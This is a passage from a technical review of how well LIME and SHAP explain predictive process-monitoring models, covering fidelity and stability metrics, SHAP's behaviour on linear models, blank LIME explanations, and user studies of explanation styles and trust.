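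The 2021 preprint measured recall with much longer lists, which had as many features as the tree's longest path, up to two-thirds of all features. With these lists, recall on Adult Income was 0.76 for LIME and 0.99 for SHAP. The drop to 0.15 and 0.19 in 2023 came far more from the shorter lists than from any change in the explanations.

The researchers chose the 5% cut-off after trying ten values from 5% to 50%. It gave the best balance of precision and recall in 49 of the 88 combinations where the choice mattered. But the cut-off shortened both lists for most of the models and only one list for trees.

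The rank correlation needs no cut-off, but it has a similar problem. Adult Income has 104 columns. If a path uses five of them and the other 99 tie for last place, an explanation that gives all 104 columns different weights cannot get a tau-b above about 0.31, even if it ranks the five true features first and in the right order. LIME's 0.24 is not far below that. SHAP gives a weight of exactly zero to features the tree never uses, so it can reproduce many of the ties and score higher.

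### What SHAP calculates for a linear model

SHAP's poor results on linear and logistic regression have a different cause. The group took the size of a coefficient, w, as the true importance of a feature. For linear models, however, the version of SHAP they used calculates

φ = w · (x − E[x])

where x is the feature's value in this case and E[x] is its average.

An invented model predicts that a loan application will take 10 days, plus 3 for each call and 1 for each missing document. The average application has two calls and one missing document, so the model predicts 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 days. For an application with two calls and five missing documents, it predicts 10 + 6 + 5 = 21 days. For this application, SHAP gives the calls a weight of 3 · (2 − 2) = 0 and the documents a weight of 1 · (5 − 1) = 4.

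By the group's standard, the calls are the only true feature, because their coefficient is 3 and the documents' is 1. SHAP ranks the documents first, so its precision and recall are both zero, and its rank correlation is −1. Yet the application takes four days longer than average, and SHAP correctly attributes all four to the missing documents. The coefficients instead measure how much the prediction would change with one more call or one more missing document. SHAP's zero for calls would mislead a clerk only if the clerk took it as proof that the model ignores them.

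So the low scores do not show that SHAP is unfaithful to linear models. Velmurugan and colleagues themselves give the formula and note that SHAP values are not defined as importance to the model, but they still state in their summary of strengths and weaknesses that SHAP cannot work accurately with linear and logistic regression. LIME has an advantage in this comparison because its weights are also coefficients of a linear model.

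The coefficients are also the same for every case, although each explanation is meant to be about one case. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a logistic regression that has two inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.422. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, only the first adds to the result.

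### The dispute over true importance

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the group's test in an online catalogue with eleven other works that use transparent models. Some compare lists of features and others compare the weights directly, a choice that can reverse the result.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on logistic regression and Naïve Bayes with 20 datasets. They used the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, because in both models this is a sum with one term per feature. For logistic regression the term is w · x. For Naïve Bayes it is the logarithm of how many times more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other. They took these terms as the features' true importance and compared the resulting rankings with those from LIME and SHAP using Spearman's correlation, which also runs from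 −1 to 1.

For Naïve Bayes on Adult Income, LIME scored 0.72 and SHAP 0.40. In the 2023 study, SHAP scored 0.67 and LIME 0.48. The two studies differ in several ways, including the correlation and the scaling of the columns, but the most important difference is how they compared a feature's likelihoods under the two classes. Velmurugan and colleagues subtracted them, while Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues in effect divided them. Division is closer to what the model does, because Naïve Bayes multiplies likelihoods. Suppose the bell curves give one feature likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1 for the two classes, and another feature 10 and 9. Subtraction ranks the second feature as more important, with a difference of 1 against 0.1, but the first feature doubles the odds while the second raises them by only 11%.

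For logistic regression, w · x depends on where the scale starts, which weakens Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' defense of their terms as the only decomposition the model uses. In the loan model, five missing documents contribute 5 days. If six documents are required and the model uses the number received instead, its formula becomes 16 days, plus 3 per call, minus 1 per document received. All predictions stay the same, and SHAP's value is 4 either way, but the documents now contribute −1 day instead of 5.

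With the standard scaling used by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, LIME scored higher than SHAP on logistic regression, by 0.50 to 0.40 on average. With two other common scalings, SHAP scored higher, by 0.40 to 0.15 and by 0.62 to 0.32, though the models' accuracy hardly changed. Scaling made little difference for Naïve Bayes, and they asked why. The reason is probably that rescaling moves the zero point, which changes w · x but not the ratio of two likelihoods.

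Their results also suggest that a method's score can depend on the software used to run it. They included a third method, Local Permutation Importance, which replaces one feature with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. When the output is a sum with one term per feature, this average equals the SHAP value with the opposite sign, provided both methods use the same comparison data. The researchers ignored signs, so the two methods should have scored the same. But the permutation method averaged 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.63 for Naïve Bayes, while SHAP averaged 0.40 for both. The gap probably comes from how the SHAP program estimated its values or from the data it used for comparison.

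In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) object to using coefficients as the truth for LIME and SHAP. Their earlier version, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), made a similar point about slopes, which can be negative where a feature's contribution is positive. For instance, if each guarantor shortens a loan application by two days, having none adds two days relative to the average of one guarantor.

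They therefore converted the output of every method into contributions before comparing it with the model. On six models of housing, criminal-justice and credit data, SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement in direction, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. This is nearly the opposite of the group's result for linear models. It shows that the SHAP program accurately calculated the contributions it is designed to calculate, and that LIME's errors remain after the conversion. It does not prove that SHAP's definition of a contribution is the right one, because the standard of comparison used the same definition.

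The agreement weakens when features interact, for example when a call adds three days only if a document is missing. There is then no single correct way to divide the three days between the call and the document, so Carmichael and Scheirer compared only the sum of the two weights with the joint effect. Even by this lenient standard, all five methods they tested, including SHAP, made larger errors as the number of features and interactions grew across 2,000 artificial models. Large tree ensembles such as the group's XGBoost process models can contain many such interactions, unlike the transparent linear models in the 2023 study, which contain none.

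## How fidelity differs from stability and from usefulness to people

The group also tested stability, which is how similar the explanations are when a program explains the same prediction repeatedly. Stability is easier to measure than fidelity because it only requires comparing explanations with one another, but this also means a stable explanation can still be false.

### Two measures of stability

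Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Stability of Post-hoc Explanations for Business Process Predictions*, generated ten explanations of each prediction. From each explanation they took the features in the top quarter of the weight range, so if the weights ran from 0 to 1, they took those above 0.75. They then compared these sets using a formula from research on feature selection (choosing which columns to give a model):

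Set stability = 1 − [ (1/d) · Σ sᵢ² ] / [ (k̄/d) · (1 − k̄/d) ]

Here d is the number of columns, k̄ is the average number of features in a set, and sᵢ² is the variance of feature i's presence, counted as 1 if it is in the set and 0 if not. The denominator is roughly the variance we would expect if each explanation's features were chosen at random.

Suppose the row for application 1042 has four columns, and each of four explanations picks two of them. All four pick the number of calls, three also pick the amount, and the other picks the duration. The variance is 0.25 for the amount, 0.25 for the duration and 0 for the other two columns, an average of 0.125. The denominator is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.125/0.25 = 0.5, whereas identical sets would score 1.

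The second measure uses the weights of all features:

Weight stability = 1 − (1/d) · Σ σᵢ² / |μᵢ|

where μᵢ is the mean of feature i's weights across the explanations and σᵢ² is their variance. This also has a maximum of 1, but it has no minimum, and it depends on the units. If the calls have a weight of 0.2 in one explanation and 0.4 in another, the mean is 0.3 and the variance 0.01, so the ratio is about 0.03. In percentage points, the same weights are 20 and 40, with a mean of 30, a variance of 100 and a ratio of about 3.3. If the calls were the only feature, the score would drop from 0.97 to −2.3 although the explanations were the same. Comparing methods or models whose weights are on different scales is therefore risky.

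Features with an average weight near zero cause another problem. Weights of −0.10 and 0.12 have a mean of 0.01 and a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.21, so a feature that hardly matters can lower the score more than an important one. This may be why LIME's explanations of one set of logistic regression predictions on the Production log scored −0.08 for weight stability but 0.84 for set stability, which has neither problem.

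### Results for LIME and SHAP

The researchers used the same three event logs as in the fidelity tests, with prefixes of up to 20 steps, and explained both XGBoost and logistic regression models. SHAP scored 1.00 on both measures in every setting. They had expected this because the two versions of SHAP they used calculate the weights directly from a model's trees or coefficients, without random sampling. LIME's set stability varied widely.

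| Model | Buckets and encoding | Production | Sepsis | BPIC2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Single bucket, aggregate | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| | Length buckets, aggregate | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| | Length buckets, index-based | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | Single bucket, aggregate | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | Length buckets, aggregate | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| | Length buckets, index-based | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

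Velmurugan and colleagues link LIME's instability to its random sampling, which becomes less reliable as rows get longer. On BPIC2012 with index-based encoding, rows had between 11 and 1,257 columns, and stability tended to fall as rows got longer. With a single bucket, where every row had 133 columns, stability stayed about level.

But length is not the only cause. With length buckets and aggregate encoding, BPIC2012 rows never had more than 133 columns, yet the XGBoost score was 0.38, less than half the single-bucket score. LIME was also more stable for logistic regression than for XGBoost in all nine comparisons, even though the rows were the same length. The output of logistic regression changes smoothly, so LIME's linear model probably fits it about equally well whichever variations LIME draws.

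### Stable explanations can be wrong

On BPIC2012, SHAP had perfect stability but scored only 0.40 to 0.42 when the group tested fidelity by changing the inputs. An explanation method can be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a program that always gave all the weight to the first column would be perfectly stable, whichever columns the model used.

Instability is a reason to doubt fidelity, because if two explanations of the same prediction rank different features first, at least one of them has the order wrong. In 2020, Velmurugan and colleagues therefore expected less stable explanations to be less faithful, but they found no such pattern. Explanations for the Sepsis log were the least stable, yet their fidelity scores were comparable to those for the other logs. They think this is because combining ten explanations before the fidelity test removed much of the random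 variation.

If so, the LIME fidelity scores apply to the combined list, and an analyst who runs LIME only once may get a less faithful explanation. In the 2023 article, Velmurugan and colleagues similarly found that LIME's fidelity did not fall as the number of columns grew. They averaged five explanations, and their widest tables also consisted mostly of categorical columns, which LIME varies less. Combining explanations might help in practice too, but LIME took longer on rows with more columns, so repeating it takes the most time where it is most needed.

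SHAP's perfect stability also depends on which version of SHAP is used. When Yaacov and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME and their own causal method in August 2026, they used KernelSHAP, which estimates the weights from samples. For each dataset, they explained ten correct predictions ten times each and scored how similar the results were on a different index, where 1 again means perfect stability. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. On the other ten, it scored between 0.77 and 1.00 for XGBoost, but between 0.23 and 1.00 for a neural network.

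The causal method was more stable than LIME on 17 of the 22 datasets for the neural network, but on only 11 for XGBoost. The correlation between LIME's stability and case length was −0.66 for the neural network and only −0.16 for XGBoost.

Yaacov and colleagues used a test other than fidelity, adding events in order of importance until every case in the data that shared those events had the same prediction. They treat a small set as a sign of an accurate ranking. But in some logs almost every case is unique; one municipal log has 576 different sequences among 577 cases. A few events may then occur together in only one case, and the set passes the test simply because there is no other case to compare.

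### Blank explanations

LIME sometimes gave every feature a weight of zero, which left the explanation blank. This happened with all the explanations of the XGBoost model for BPIC2012 cases with 14 completed steps. The model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0, so it did not correctly identify any case of the outcome it was meant to detect. The researchers counted ten blank explanations as perfectly stable, so stability peaked for a model with the lowest possible F1-score. The second formula is undefined here because the variance and the mean are both zero.

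Velmurugan and colleagues suggest using such peaks as a warning sign. If a model makes the same forecast whatever the input, LIME's linear model can match it without using any feature. The logistic regression models for BPIC2012 cases with two and five steps also predicted a single class for all or most cases, and LIME's explanations were often blank. Blank explanations occurred only when length buckets were combined with aggregate encoding. The researchers think this combination leaves each model with too little data, and that aggregate encoding also discards the order of the steps.

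The Production log does not fit this account. Some of its XGBoost models were poor or predicted only one class, but LIME returned no blank explanations for them. Its logistic regression models were accurate and predicted both classes, yet about 60% of the cases had blank explanations. The researchers suspect that the log's small size and great variety caused this, but they did not find the cause. Similarly, on BPIC2012, every explanation was blank for a logistic regression model that had an F1-score of 0.62 and split its predictions 40 to 60 between the classes.

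These exceptions are evidence against LIME as well as against the warning sign. A logistic regression model that makes different forecasts for different cases must have at least one nonzero coefficient. LIME's lists of zeros were therefore incomplete, though perfectly stable, because they left out something the model uses, even if its effect near a particular case is tiny.

Blanks can also inflate the averages, but probably not by much here. If 60% of the Production cases scored 1 because of blanks, the others must still have averaged about 0.95 to give the 0.98 in the table.

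### SHAP for users, LIME for engineers?

Velmurugan and colleagues suggest that SHAP may suit end users better because it is consistent, and that LIME may be more useful to engineers looking for faults in a model. But they observed that SHAP rarely gave blank explanations, even for models that always made the same prediction. This seems to be a reason not to give SHAP explanations to end users, who are less likely than engineers to notice that the model is broken.

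However, a model's probabilities can vary while its predicted class stays the same. Suppose a model gives every loan application a probability of failure between 0.60 and 0.90, averaging 0.75, and so always predicts failure. For an application at 0.90, SHAP divides the 0.15 difference from the average among the features, and this division may be accurate. If the probability were the same for every possible row, an exact SHAP calculation would give every feature a weight of zero. SHAP's non-zero weights therefore suggest that the models still responded to their inputs, though the researchers do not report how much the probabilities varied. LIME uses only variations near the case, where the output may barely change, so both methods could be right.

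Even accurate weights can mislead a clerk here. They explain why this application is at 0.90 instead of the average of 0.75, but the clerk probably wants to know why the model forecasts failure, which it does for everyone. An engineer should therefore check the model before users see its explanations. Counting how often the model predicts each class is simpler and more reliable than waiting for LIME to return blanks.

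In 2023, Velmurugan and colleagues again recommended SHAP for end users, this time because its weights measure contributions to a prediction rather than importance to the model. They advised against both methods where every relevant factor may matter, as in medical decisions, because both can omit important features. They did not base any of this advice on tests with users.

### False explanations and trust

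Velmurugan and colleagues argue in the 2023 article that a false explanation may lead a person to trust a wrong prediction or distrust a correct one. For instance, a model's only reason for predicting that application 1042 will fail may be that clerk 27 handled it. If the explanation instead names a missing income statement, a loan officer may be convinced and accept a bad prediction. Conversely, if the model has a good reason for its prediction but the explanation names clerk 27, the officer would reject it.

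People respond to an explanation's content and presentation and usually cannot see whether it matches the model, so fidelity does not directly determine whether they trust it. But an officer who relies on an explanation to judge a forecast needs it to be accurate. A faithful explanation should reduce trust in the forecast when it reveals that the forecast rests on a bad reason.

### What user studies found

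In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues interviewed eight experts in business process management, four of whom also knew machine learning. During the interviews, which lasted 68 to 109 minutes, the experts used three kinds of plot to make decisions in two invented scenarios, one about treating fractures and one about closing bank accounts. One plot showed SHAP weights for a single prediction, another showed how the weights changed during a case, and the third showed average outcomes for the whole log.

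The experts generally found the plots easy to use, but some reached the expected decision for the wrong reasons. In one task, four of them looked only at the last point on the plot and ignored how unstable the weights had been before it. The machine learning experts were more cautious, and one often refused to recommend anything because the plots showed only correlations.

This caution seems justified. In one task, the model predicted a slow recovery, with a large weight on the patient's lack of a rehabilitation prescription. The researchers' expected answer was to recommend rehabilitation. But even a perfectly faithful weight describes only how the model makes its forecast. Prescribing rehabilitation might change the forecast without helping the patient, for example if doctors had mostly prescribed it to patients who were already likely to recover quickly.

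In *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics*, Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues (2022) added explanations based on Shapley values to IBM's process mining software and tested whether users could understand them. They measured how accurately users completed tasks, how difficult users found the tasks and how usable the system was.

The largest of these studies is *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* by Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025). They trained a random forest on a Dutch loan log, to which they had added partly random values for features such as income and credit score. Then 179 participants, mostly students and people recruited online, judged four applications, two of which the model had forecast correctly and two incorrectly. Participants decided whether to agree with each forecast, saw an explanation and decided again.

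The researchers divided them at random into six groups of about 30. They told half the groups that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw forecasts from the same model. Each group saw one style of explanation: feature weights from LIME, if-then rules, or counterfactuals, which are changes to an application that would give a different forecast. The table gives the average number of correct decisions and of agreements with the model, both out of four.

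| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Feature weights | 2.14 | 2.21 | 3.17 | 2.90 |
| 96% | Rules | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| 96% | Counterfactuals | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.59 | 3.41 |
| 63% | Feature weights | 2.13 | 2.45 | 3.42 | 3.16 |
| 63% | Rules | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactuals | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.16 | 3.48 |

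Most groups made only slightly more correct decisions than the two they would have made by always agreeing with the model. Participants agreed with about three forecasts out of four, although only two were right, which Chae and colleagues interpret as over-reliance.

Only counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, by 0.31 on average (p = 0.002). Feature weights significantly reduced agreement, by 0.27 (p = 0.025), but the improvement in decisions was not significant. No explanation style significantly changed participants' confidence. Participants were most satisfied with the rules and least satisfied with the counterfactuals, so satisfaction was a poor guide to which explanations helped. No group decided twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from deciding a second time.

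Chae and colleagues also report that participants who believed the model was less accurate made better decisions before they saw any explanation (p = 0.026). Most of this difference comes from the group with 1.70 correct decisions. Before the explanations, its members had received the same information as the other two groups told 96%, which scored 2.14 and 2.27, so its low score is probably due to chance. The evidence that a lower stated accuracy makes people more critical is therefore weak.

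None of these three user studies measured fidelity. Chae and colleagues did not check whether LIME's weights matched the random forest, so the weights may have failed to help because people could not use them or because they were wrong. Counterfactuals have the advantage that researchers can check them by running the changed application through the model to see whether the forecast changes. To separate the effect of style from that of fidelity, researchers would have to give people true and false explanations of the same forecasts in the same style and compare their decisions.
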